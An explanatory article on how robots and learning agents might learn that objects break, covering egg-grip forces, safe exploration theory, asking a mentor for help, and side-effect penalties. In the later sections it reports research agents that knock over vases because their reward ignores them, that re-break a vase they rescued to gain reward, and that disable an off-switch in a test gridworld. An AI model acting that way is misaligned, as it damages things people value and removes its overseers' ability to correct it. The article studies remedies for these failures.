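# Can embodied and simulated agents learn that objects can be damaged?

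## What it means to learn that an object can be damaged

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes, acts, and can change its behaviour based on the results. An embodied agent acts through a body, which may be a real robot arm or a simulated one inside a physics program. Embodied agents learn much of their skill at gripping, pushing, stacking and carrying objects by trial and error, and some of the objects break. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and AI safety therefore ask whether such an agent can learn that objects are breakable, how it would learn this, and how many objects it would break in the process.

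Consider a two-fingered gripper closing on a raw egg. The fingers have to press hard enough for friction to hold the egg up, and gently enough for the shell to survive. Han (2026), in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects*, writes this as two limits on the gripping force F:

mg/ν < F < F_max

Here m is the object's mass, g is gravitational acceleration, ν is the coefficient of friction between finger and object, and F_max is the force at which the object fails. The object slips if the grip force is below the lower limit and is damaged if the force exceeds the upper limit. A robot has no values for these limits when it encounters an unfamiliar object.

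Both limits are easy to estimate for eggs. Sutanto, Abu-Qbeitah and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging common notions on how eggs break*, weighed and crushed supermarket eggs. The average egg had a mass of 59 grams, which puts the lower limit near 1.2 newtons (N), assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5 for illustration. Eggs lying on their sides cracked at 45.2 N on average, so an egg tolerates a fairly wide range of forces. Kang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper*, put the workable range at 2 to 5 N for tofu and 0.9 to 1.8 N for a potato chip. They also point out that the Franka Hand, a mainstream commercial gripper, cannot press with less than 30 N.

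Damage is a lasting loss of an object's form or function that the agent cannot undo. Cracking an egg is damage, but nudging it across the table is not, since the agent can nudge it back. A damage signal is information that damage has happened or is near, and it may come from a force sensor, a simulator or a person shouting. When real objects are scarce, an experimenter may let the agent practise on a surrogate object, a cheap or reusable substitute, such as a hollow plaster shell, that breaks in place of the real thing. A side effect is a change to the world that the task does not require and the agent's goal does not include, such as breaking an egg by sweeping it off the counter while fetching the salt. Theorists usually use a vase as the example.

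### Why damage is hard to learn

An eggshell cracks with almost no warning. In Sutanto and colleagues' tests, the force rose in a straight line as the plates closed, then dropped sharply at the first crack. An egg on its side went from contact to fracture in about 0.21 mm. At that stiffness, roughly 210 N per millimetre, a finger that travels a tenth of a millimetre too far adds about 21 N. The breaking point is a threshold, which is hard to learn because most learning methods improve by making small corrections to small errors. A grip of 20 N and a grip just short of the crack both look like complete success, so a learner could make a thousand safe grips at 20 N and still learn almost nothing about what 40 N would do.

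Looking at an object or squeezing it lightly doesn't reliably reveal how much force will damage it. *The secret to protecting next-gen spacecraft might be eggshells*, an article on shell mechanics, reports that a shell with tiny cracks is as rigid as a sound one but breaks more easily. A robot that measured stiffness with a cautious squeeze would get the same reading from both.

Eggs also vary in breaking force, with a standard deviation of 5.5 N in the crushing tests. *A Water-Hydraulic, Electronics-Free Robotic Hand for Remote Manipulation with Adjustable Transmission-path Compliance* (2026) describes a robot finger pressing on a raw egg with 40 N as the practical upper target, "not as a guaranteed safe load". If breaking forces follow a bell curve with Sutanto and colleagues' mean and spread, about one egg in six cracks before 40 N. Reducing the risk to one in a thousand requires a force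 below about 28 N, and the Franka Hand cannot grip that gently. Average shell strength also fell by about 13 percent between week 39 and week 52 as the hens aged in *Sea urchin waste as valuable alternative source of calcium* (2025), a feeding trial. A camera would miss the change in Kang and colleagues' cherry tomato, which looks almost the same after two days of softening but needs the fingers to close to a different width.

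Damage can also build up gradually or stay hidden at first. Beveridge and Nayar (2026) note in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?* that repeated careless handling can wear an object out even when no single grasp does visible harm. They also gripped an apple and imaged it under patterned light, which showed signs of bruising beneath skin that looked sound. A banana's bruise appeared a day after the grasp. An agent that checked for visible damage right after letting go would have marked both grasps as successes.

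Breaking an egg is permanent, which limits the data an agent can collect. Each egg yields only one measurement of its breaking point, and taking that measurement destroys the egg. The agent therefore has to infer the next egg's limit from other eggs or from some indirect sign.

Brittle objects, such as eggshells, glass and potato chips, spring back from any load up to a limit and then crack suddenly. Ductile objects, such as drinks cans, yield first, which means that past a certain load they deform permanently but stay in one piece. Han notes that thin cardboard and aluminium plates behave like springs over some range of force, but near the yield limit their resisting force drops and the dent becomes permanent. Han's controller uses this drop as a damage signal. The gripper tightens slowly, and if the measured force falls below a set fraction of the commanded force, the controller records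 that force as the maximum for the object. Finding this maximum may leave a small dent in a ductile object, but it breaks an egg.

### How agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from trial and reward. At each step the world is in some state (where the fingers are, how hard they press, whether the shell is whole). The agent takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number; a negative reward is a penalty. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The egg's breaking force is part of the state, but the agent never observes it.

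Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 for each egg it places in a carton and a penalty of 10 for each egg it cracks. A grip that cracks a fraction p of the eggs gets an average reward of 1 − 11p per egg, so it beats doing nothing as long as it cracks fewer than one egg in eleven. Without the penalty, the average is 1 − p, and cracking an egg matters only because the agent misses the reward for placing it. Cracking an egg that isn't part of the task, such as one on the counter, then has no effect on the agent's reward.

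Exploration is acting to find out what actions do, whether or not they serve the current task. An agent that learns by trial alone can find F_max only by exploring, which breaks eggs. So many researchers let agents practise in a simulator, where a broken egg requires only a reset, and then run the resulting policy on a real robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. Beveridge and Nayar trained their grip-force model on 200,000 simulated grasps before testing it on 29 real fruits and vegetables. An agent can learn about breakage in a simulator only if the programmers let things break, for instance by giving each object a health value that falls under load.

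In imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations instead of trial and error. Kang and colleagues had a person operate the gripper remotely, recorded 50 demonstrations for each task, and trained a network to reproduce the force that the person applied at each moment. Careful demonstrations contain few broken chips, so they give the network few examples of the damage that people are avoiding. A standard imitation policy that predicted force tended to press too hard and break things, even though it was trained on the same demonstrations. A version that corrected its grip from touch more than 30 times a second did better.

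A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the present state and an action. An agent with a good world model can predict that a 50 N grip would crack an egg and reject that grip without touching the egg. The data is again the difficulty, because a model trained only on intact eggs has no examples from which to predict a cracked one.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They learn mostly from demonstrations, and *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026) observes that they act on what the image shows, though some variants add touch. In *PhysCaP*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three VLAs to pick the one empty cup from four simulated cups that could be told apart only by weight. The VLAs succeeded in 0, 4 and 23 percent of trials, while picking a cup at random would succeed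 in 25 percent. An agent that lifted cups to weigh them first reached 78 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the weighing agent, which could read the true mass from the simulator after each proper lift, while the VLAs ran as published, without training for this task. The result is still relevant to damage because an object's breaking strength is at least as hard to see as its weight.

### Four abilities

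The claim that a robot "knows that eggs break" can refer to several abilities, and an agent may have one without the others.

It may mean detecting damage that has already happened. This is easy with eggs. *The avian egg exhibits general allometric invariances in mechanical design* reports that the load drops suddenly when an egg fractures, often with a cracking sound. Detection need not involve any learning, since a fixed rule like Han's is enough. To test for detection, an experimenter can let the agent handle a mixture of objects, some of which get damaged, and compare its judgments with an independent inspection. The comparison should count both false alarms and misses. The mixture should include some bruised apples, because otherwise a detector that only catches obvious damage will look better than it is.

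Prediction means foreseeing damage before acting. The tester has to ask the model whether a grip will crack an egg, or at what force the egg will crack, before the fingers move. Someone then carries out the action and scores the answer. The test set needs some objects that survive, such as a steel ball painted like an egg, because a model that always answers "it will break" would get a perfect score on real eggs under a heavy load.

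An agent can predict that an object will crack and still go ahead if its reward doesn't penalise the damage. The kind of avoidance that matters most for safety is sparing an object when the agent has never been penalised for harming it. The natural test is a task in which the fastest way to finish damages something the reward leaves out, with no penalty for harming that object at any point in training. But an agent that is gentle with everything would also pass. Beveridge and Nayar's system estimates an object's mass, elasticity and friction from touch during the grasp, and computes the smallest force that will hold it. It does not estimate a breaking point. It avoids damaging a peach because it presses no harder than lifting requires, and it would treat a stone the same way. Its gentleness is therefore very little evidence that it represents fragility. A sharper test would pair objects of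 the same shape and weight, one fragile and one tough, in a task where a firmer grip saves time, and check whether the agent holds back only with the fragile one.

Gripping more gently can also raise the risk of dropping the object. In Beveridge and Nayar's simulations, a constant 3 N grip almost never failed to lift the object but used about 2 N more than needed, while their own method used only 0.2 N more than needed and succeeded 95 percent of the time. Because dropping an object can break it just as crushing can, the useful measure is the safe completion rate, the share of trials in which the task is done and nothing is damaged beyond a stated limit. Choosing that limit takes some thought. Kang and colleagues counted a grasp as a failure if it squeezed a cherry tomato by 23 percent or more of its width, and they counted a chip as broken if visible fragments came off but not if it only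 shed powder at the edges.

Transfer means applying the lesson to unfamiliar objects. Kang and colleagues trained on four kinds of chip and tested on two others with new shapes, sizes and surfaces. Their touch-driven policy succeeded in 36.7 percent of trials, against 1.7 percent for the standard imitation policy. The policy did generalise, but only from chips to other chips, as they acknowledge. A stronger test would train an agent on eggs and wine glasses, then present a light bulb. It would score only the first attempt, because an agent that grows careful after breaking three bulbs has learned from the bulbs, not from the eggs and glasses. The test should also include objects that look alike but differ in fragility, such as a plastic wine glass and a real one.

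### An early study of hidden properties

Agents can learn some hidden properties of objects without breaking anything. Denil, Agrawal and colleagues showed this as early as 2016 in *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulated environments, an agent interacted freely with some objects and then answered a question about them. It received a reward only after answering, positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. The agent decided when to stop experimenting, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

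In one environment, the agent had to identify the heaviest of four equally sized blocks. The masses changed randomly between episodes and were unrelated to appearance, so the agent had to poke the blocks and watch them move. Denil and colleagues controlled the difficulty with a parameter β, drawing the heavy block's mass from a Beta(β, 1) distribution and the others from Beta(1, β). At β = 10, the average masses are about 0.91 and 0.09, and one good poke is usually enough to tell whether a block is the heavy one. At β = 3, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, and the distributions overlap considerably. The agents learned to answer the easy version as soon as they had found one heavy block, after about two pokes on average, but on the hard version they mostly made at least four pokes, enough to try every block.

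A higher discount factor, γ, reduces the penalty for delaying a reward to keep experimenting. A reward ten steps away keeps about 60 percent of its value with γ = 0.95 and about 90 percent with γ = 0.99. Agents trained at 0.99 poked the blocks for longer in episodes where the two heaviest were close in mass. In a second environment, agents had to say how many separate pieces made up a tower of five blocks, some of them invisibly bolted together. They learned to knock the tower over and count the pieces, and answered almost perfectly. When the experimenters shortened the agent's time step, the agent took many more steps but about the same amount of simulated time, which suggests that it was waiting for the tower to fall rather than counting steps.

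Later work applied the same approach to real robots. *PhyPush* (2026) describes pushing as a widely studied way to probe for mass and friction, and Lin and colleagues' robot weighs cans by lifting them and judges the ripeness of avocados by squeezing them. Gentle handling can reveal all of these properties. Mass, for example, affects even the lightest poke. But a robot can measure breaking strength directly only by applying enough force to break the object. Denil and colleagues' agents balanced the disadvantage of gathering more information against the risk of a wrong answer, and no experiment could ruin the object they were studying. Indirect measurement partly avoids the need to break things. *Advances in Nondestructive Technologies for External Eggshell Quality Evaluation* (2025) reviews methods that estimate shell strength from the sound or vibration of a tapped egg, though calibrating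 them presumably requires crushing many eggs.

For some time, research on learning by interaction left out breakage. In *Learning About Objects by Learning to Interact with Them*, Lohmann, Salvador and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to find objects in simulated rooms and estimate their relative mass by applying forces to them, which it could do even for kinds of objects it had never touched. They mention that a strong push might break a glass, but they list this with changing shadows as a source of noise in the training signal.

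## What theory says about learning from breakage

### The price of finding a breaking point

A robot that measures breaking strength directly has to break something, and a well-known puzzle gives the cheapest way to do it. Someone has k equally strong eggs and a building with N floors, and wants to know the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. An egg that survives can fall again, while a broken egg is lost. The puzzle asks how many drops guarantee an answer in the worst case. Parks and Wills (2022), in *Two eggs any style*, take it from a 1996 puzzle collection, which used two eggs and 36 storeys. They prove that k eggs and t drops can settle a building of up to

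C(t,1) + C(t,2) + … + C(t,k)

floors, where C(t,i) is the number of ways to pick i drops out of t.

To prove the formula, we count the possible histories of a search. We can write each history as a string of letters, with B for a drop that breaks the egg and S for a drop that the egg survives. The string has at most t letters, and if the last egg breaks early, we add S's to bring it to length t. Each history then matches a different string of length t with at most k B's, and there are C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,k) such strings. A building with N floors has N + 1 possible answers, because the egg may break even from the first floor, and each answer needs a different history. Since C(t,0) = 1, subtracting one from both counts gives the formula.

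For 100 floors it works out as follows.

| Eggs | Drops needed in the worst case | Floors those drops could settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 14 | 105 |
| 3 | 9 | 129 |
| 4 | 8 | 162 |
| 5 or more | 7 | 119 or more |

With one egg and 100 floors, the searcher has to start at the first floor and go up one floor at a time, because if the egg broke after a skipped floor, there would be no egg left to test that floor. With two eggs, 14 drops are enough. The first drop is from floor 14, and if the egg breaks, the other egg has 13 drops left for the 13 floors below. If it survives, the next drops are from floors 27, 39, 50 and so on, with each jump one floor shorter because one fewer drop remains. Papadopoulos (2026), in *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem*, gives the rule for any number of eggs and shows that when eggs are scarce, the number of drops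 for k eggs and N floors is within k of (N · k!)^(1/k), which is 14.1 for two eggs and 100 floors. The second egg saves 86 drops and the third saves five. Five eggs reduce the total to seven drops, and more eggs can't reduce it further because six drops can distinguish at most 64 of the 101 possible outcomes.

Floors can stand for grip forces from 1 to 100 N. In the one-egg search, a gripper then tightens one newton at a time until the shell cracks. A gripper with a good force sensor can merge these hundred steps into one slow squeeze. The searches with several eggs matter more when each trial is a separate impact that shows only whether the object broke, as in the destructive stress tests of materials that Papadopoulos mentions. Either kind of search breaks at least one egg, unless the eggs survive the whole range.

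A robot seldom needs to know the exact limit, though. It can learn from one successful grip at 5 N that this force works for an egg, without breaking any. The breakage in the table applies to a robot that must work close to the limit, such as one gripping a potato chip, where the workable range is less than a newton wide.

The formula also rests on assumptions that real eggs don't meet. Parks and Wills assume that all the eggs are equally strong and that surviving a fall doesn't weaken an egg. If falls do weaken the shell, an egg that breaks from floor 50 may have broken because it had already fallen from floors 14, 27 and 39, in which case the search gives a limit that is too low. This affects the one-egg search most, because it drops the same egg from each floor in turn. Using a new egg for each drop avoids the wear, but the 14-drop search then uses up to 14 eggs instead of two.

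Variation between eggs matters far more than the difference between nine drops and 14. If one egg cracks at 40 N, the search rule discards every higher force, although the next egg might hold at 50 N. Because each egg has its own threshold, the searcher has to estimate how the thresholds are spread. Given the standard deviation of 5.5 N in Sutanto and colleagues' crushing tests, estimating the average breaking force to within 1 N at 95 percent confidence requires crushing about 116 eggs. Confirming by trial alone that a certain grip cracks fewer than one egg in a thousand requires gripping about 3,000 new eggs without a single crack.

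### Exploring only where there is a way back

Unlike the egg-dropper, a robot learning in a kitchen has no stock of eggs set aside for breaking, and some of its mistakes will be permanent. Most reinforcement learning theory leaves this case out. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out that the standard exploration algorithms, which steer the agent towards states it has rarely visited, have strong guarantees only if the environment is ergodic. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, so "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A kitchen with eggs in it isn't ergodic, because no policy can make a cracked egg whole again.

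Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a requirement on the agent. Their model is a beginner with a remote-controlled helicopter, who hovers so low at first that simply cutting the power still lands it safely. The agent starts from a home state and holds a belief β, which is a probability distribution over the ways the world might work. It explores with an outbound policy π_o until a random recall time, then switches to a return policy π_r. Let B be 1 if it gets home and 0 if it doesn't. The outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy exists for which

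E_β E_{π_o} [ E_{π_r}[B] ] ≥ δ.

This means that the agent's chance of getting home, averaged over every world it considers possible, is at least δ. The agent must use the same return policy in all of those worlds, so a way back that it couldn't identify doesn't count.

Protection against breakage depends largely on how "home" is defined. A policy with δ = 0.98 leaves at most a 2 percent chance of a broken egg at recall if home means the arm at rest and every egg whole. If home is defined only by the arm's position, the robot can break every egg, return to rest and still count as perfectly safe.

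Even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so in practice the computing time can become unmanageable as the problem grows. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a map. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each naming three conditions, and the task is to decide whether every clause can have at least one true condition at the same time. On the map, the way home passes through one gate for each clause. Each gate has three doors, one for each condition, and a door opens only if its condition is true. The agent doesn't know which conditions are true, and it has some chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always decide whether a safe policy exists could therefore also solve every such puzzle.

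Moldovan and Abbeel get around this by demanding more safety than they need. They replace the uncertain transition probabilities with their averages and subtract a correction for the uncertainty:

σ(s,a) = Σ_{s'} E_β[ min(0, P(s'|s,a) − E_β P(s'|s,a)) ].

If the agent considers "this step always works" and "this step never works" equally likely, the correction is −0.5. This cancels the average success rate of 0.5, so the step can't count toward a guaranteed way back. An agent that obeys the stricter condition is provably safe, though sometimes more cautious than it needs to be. In the paper's experiments, the correction was twice as large as necessary.

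They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing a 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars, using real elevation data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater could trap it. Over 15,000 steps, an ordinary explorer reduced the uncertainty in its map by 3,214 units of entropy before getting stuck. The safe explorer reduced it by 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. These results come from one map, but the reason for them is general. A learner that disables itself stops learning, so some caution helps even when the only goal is to explore.

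The rover had two advantages that an egg-handling robot lacks. First, it could measure the height of the ground ahead before driving there, and Moldovan and Abbeel stress that learning about a move before making it is critical for safety. A robot has no comparable way to measure an egg's breaking force from a distance. Second, the rover's initial belief already included craters with slopes steep enough to trap it, though not where those slopes were. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation. Its algorithm starts from a set of safe points that someone must supply and works cautiously outwards, so it too depends on prior knowledge.

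### Why an agent that tries everything breaks everything

An agent might do without such a requirement if it learned quickly enough to stop before it broke much. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem against a strong version of this hope. It concerns agents that are certain to end up acting as well as possible in any world that a computer program could simulate. Scale the value of a policy so that 1 means the highest possible reward forever. Write V* for the best value still attainable after the history h_t, and V^π for the value of the agent's own policy π. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world,

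V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1.

This standard is lenient because it compares the agent with the best it can still do from its current state. An agent that has broken every egg in the house meets the standard if it acts as well as it can from then on.

The theorem makes one assumption about the true world, that the agent's value never approaches 1, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. Under this assumption, any event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities with even a small fixed chance of bringing E about. The paper's title refers to the case where E is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because it has lost so much freedom of action. E could also be the breaking of a particular vase, in which case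 the agent will break the vase at some point unless it loses the ability to.

The proof uses a lemma that such an agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose it squeezes eggs at 50 N only a finite number of times, say seven, although the opportunity keeps coming up. A second world could be identical to the real one until the eighth squeeze and pay the maximum reward forever after it. The agent never makes the eighth squeeze, so both worlds look the same to it and it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, though, it keeps passing up the squeeze that would earn the maximum reward, so its value stays below the best attainable, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent therefore squeezes at 50 N infinitely often. If each attempt at an event succeeds with a probability of at least ε, the chance that the event hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n,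 which goes to zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The theorem doesn't specify when the damage happens, and it applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable world in advance. A designer can avoid the result by giving up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that weighs every computable world by its prior probability, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues work through a simplified case with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent starts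 with even odds that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, so the agent tries it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99 percent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action. This seems like the right behaviour for an egg-handling robot, but how many eggs the robot breaks depends on the prior someone chooses for it.

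### Asking for help

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Trial and error fails here however clever the agent is, but the agent can do well if it can ask someone who already knows.

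Cohen and colleagues built such an agent, called Mentee. It keeps a set of beliefs about the world and about how its mentor behaves, and estimates how much those beliefs would change if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over goes to zero. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor:

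lim inf (V^Mentee − V^mentor) ≥ 0 with probability 1.

In a 10 by 10 grid where a fifth of the cells held traps that deducted 30 points a step forever, Mentee outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell in. It also outperformed its mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7 percent of steps. The guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, so the agent can still fall into a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

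Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask how much supervision safety requires. At each of T steps the agent sees an input x_t and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability that action y_t avoids catastrophe at that step, where a catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor:

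R_T = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, y_t).

The agent never observes a payoff. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so nothing has to break for it to learn.

The agent needs a way to apply what it learns in one situation to another. Plaut and his co-authors assume local generalisation, which means that if the agent takes the mentor's action from a similar input x' instead of the right action for x, the payoff changes by at most L‖x − x'‖, for some constant L.

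This assumption is not enough. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret goes to 1, which means near-certain catastrophe even where the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections and sets the safe action in each one independently, so an answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others. With few questions, the agent never asks about most sections and can only guess there. The payoffs must match at the borders between sections, which limits the risk from each wrong guess to at most L/2f, where f is the number of sections. But the number of wrong guesses is proportional to T. If f grows more slowly than T but faster than the number of questions, these small risks accumulate until catastrophe is nearly certain.

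The positive result also requires the mentor's behaviour to be simple enough that an agent could learn to imitate it if mistakes were harmless (technically, it must have finite VC or Littlestone dimension). The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning rule, but it queries the mentor at random now and then, and whenever the current input is too far from every input for which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The learning rule keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. With n-dimensional inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) while the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

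Both quantities improve, but slowly. With one-dimensional inputs, halving the regret takes a run eight times as long, and the agent asks on the order of 100,000 questions in a million steps. With ten dimensions, halving the regret takes a run about two million times as long, and the agent asks a question on roughly 72 percent of its first million steps. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so a practical version would need a compact description of the scene in which distances correspond to differences in danger.

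Local generalisation can hold even for brittle objects, where 44 N is safe for an average egg and 46 N isn't, because it restricts only how the mentor's own actions carry over between similar situations. A mentor who grips every egg at 5 N satisfies it easily, even if some eggs have hairline cracks that no camera can see. Objects that look alike but need different handling are harder. If the mentor squeezes a plastic wine glass firmly and the robot's description of the scene represents a real one as very similar, the robot copies the grip and breaks the glass. Plaut and Liévano-Karim's group reply to a similar worry, about spots on X-rays that become dangerous above a certain size, that a good description would represent the safe and dangerous cases as very different. That is fair, but someone who could write such a description for wine glasses would already know which ones break.

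Their 2025 paper also shows that the agent can earn a high reward while avoiding disaster, which the 2024 paper had left open. Both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than T, in worlds with infinitely many states and no resets. The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly the mentor's reward. Another version of the result, which adds up the payoffs instead of multiplying them, suits kitchens better than the one about catastrophe. Its regret measures what Plaut and colleagues call the "total amount of irreversible damage", and the excess over the mentor's own damage still goes to zero, so the robot ends up breaking hardly any more eggs than the person who taught it.

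### Predicting the break and causing it anyway

Unlike the ignorant agents discussed so far, the agent in AI safety's best-known example of damage may know what will happen. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot whose job is to carry a box across a room with a vase on the shortest path. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot knocks the vase over. The paper explains that a reward that covers only one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest.

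Suppose a robot is in a grid with two rows and three columns. It starts at the top left, a vase stands at the top middle, and the goal is at the top right. Driving over the vase takes two moves, and the detour along the bottom row takes four. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the straight route is worth 0.9 and the detour about 0.73. Even an agent with a perfect model of vases would therefore drive over the vase.

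The obvious way to teach an agent not to break a vase is to penalise it for doing so. This often works for a named object whose breakage someone can detect, and a common variant penalises contact force. One of the two known failure modes is that the agent learns to do nothing, because doing nothing breaks no rules. *RLVP* (2026) reports this in tasks unrelated to vases, where training on a penalty alone, with no reward for finishing the task, drove task success to zero in every run. Its remedy is to keep the task reward as the main signal, reward compliance with a rule as well as penalising violations, and start training from a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

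*TAP* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which the penalty has too little effect. Its agents could check for danger before acting, but acting without a check usually went fine. Multiplying the penalty for a violation by 4 or 8 barely helped. Most episodes in risky worlds still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked. The cause is the training method, GRPO, which runs a task several times and scores each run by its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose one run out of eight breaks the vase and earns −P while the other seven earn 1. The bad run scores −√7, or about −2.6, whether P is 10 or 10,000, because a larger penalty increases both the run's distance from the average and the standard deviation by the same factor. If no run in a group breaks anything, that group gives the agent no reason to check. *TAP* concludes that the remedy is to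 compare policies by something other than their average result.

### Penalties on side effects

A penalty for breaking a vase doesn't protect a lamp, and nobody can list every object in a house, so several researchers have looked for one penalty that covers all unwanted changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from the observation that a broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. Designers can correct a badly chosen reward once they notice it, but doing so doesn't repair the vase. An agent that keeps many goals attainable will probably keep the designers' true goal attainable too, even if nobody has told it what that goal is.

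Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards R_1, R_2, … in addition to its main reward R. For each one, Q_i(s,a) is the discounted total the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. Writing ∅ for doing nothing,

PENALTY(s,a) = Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s,∅)

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s).

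The designer sets λ, which controls how cautious the agent is.

In the small room, the robot now has two auxiliary rewards. One gives 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole, and the other gives 1 for every step that ends with the robot on its starting tile. If the robot stays put, each is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so SCALE is 20. Driving into the vase cuts the value of the vase reward from 10 to 0 and that of the tile reward from 10 to 9, a PENALTY of 11. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, that move subtracts 0.67 × 11/20, or about 0.37, from the robot's reward. Moving down instead affects only the tile reward and subtracts about 0.03. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the robot can no longer collect either auxiliary reward, and the goal is worth 1 − λ = 0.33 instead of 1. With discounting, the straight route totals about −0.07, the detour 0.15 and staying put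 0, so the robot goes around the vase. The weight λ must stay below 1 because above it, the penalty for reaching the goal exceeds the reward, and the robot stays put.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using randomly drawn auxiliary rewards. The unwanted outcomes were pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner (Options), bumping into a pacing person (Damage), disabling an off-switch (Correction), rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt and then putting it back to break (Offset), and blocking a pallet on its way to someone (Interference).

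| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The default was thirty random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough. This is surprising because none of them resembled "don't push the crate into the corner". It suggests that a lasting change to the world affects how well an agent can pursue almost any goal. The version without planning failed the off-switch task because it looks only one step ahead and misses most of a delayed effect. A vase that wobbles for a few seconds before it falls would presumably cause the same problem.

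Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts states instead of goals. It penalises the agent for making states harder to reach than if it had never acted. The small room has eleven states. The robot can be on any of six tiles if the vase is broken, or any of the other five if it is whole. Breaking the vase puts five of the eleven states permanently out of reach, so without discounting the penalty is 5/11 of its maximum. This comparison failed in the conveyor-belt test, where the vase would have smashed if the agent had never acted. A whole vase therefore counted as a lasting deviation, so the agent collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same design choices,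 and Krakovna's group had already found that it passes the conveyor-belt test without discounting. The remaining practical difference is that relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible in a real kitchen, whereas AUP has to learn only a few value functions.

Shah and colleagues took another approach in *The Implicit Preference Information in an Initial State* (2019). When a robot arrives in a room where people live, the room already reflects what they care about. Suppose a person who didn't care about a vase had a one in twenty chance of knocking it over each day. The chance that it would still be standing after 60 days is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent, whereas a careful person's vase would almost certainly have survived. An intact vase is therefore about twenty times as likely if the person is careful, and the robot can infer that it should be careful too. This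 approach can single out the changes that people mind, which AUP can't do because it penalizes disturbing a pile of rubbish as readily as a vase. But the robot can't make the same inference from a vase delivered that morning.

### What the agent's model has to contain

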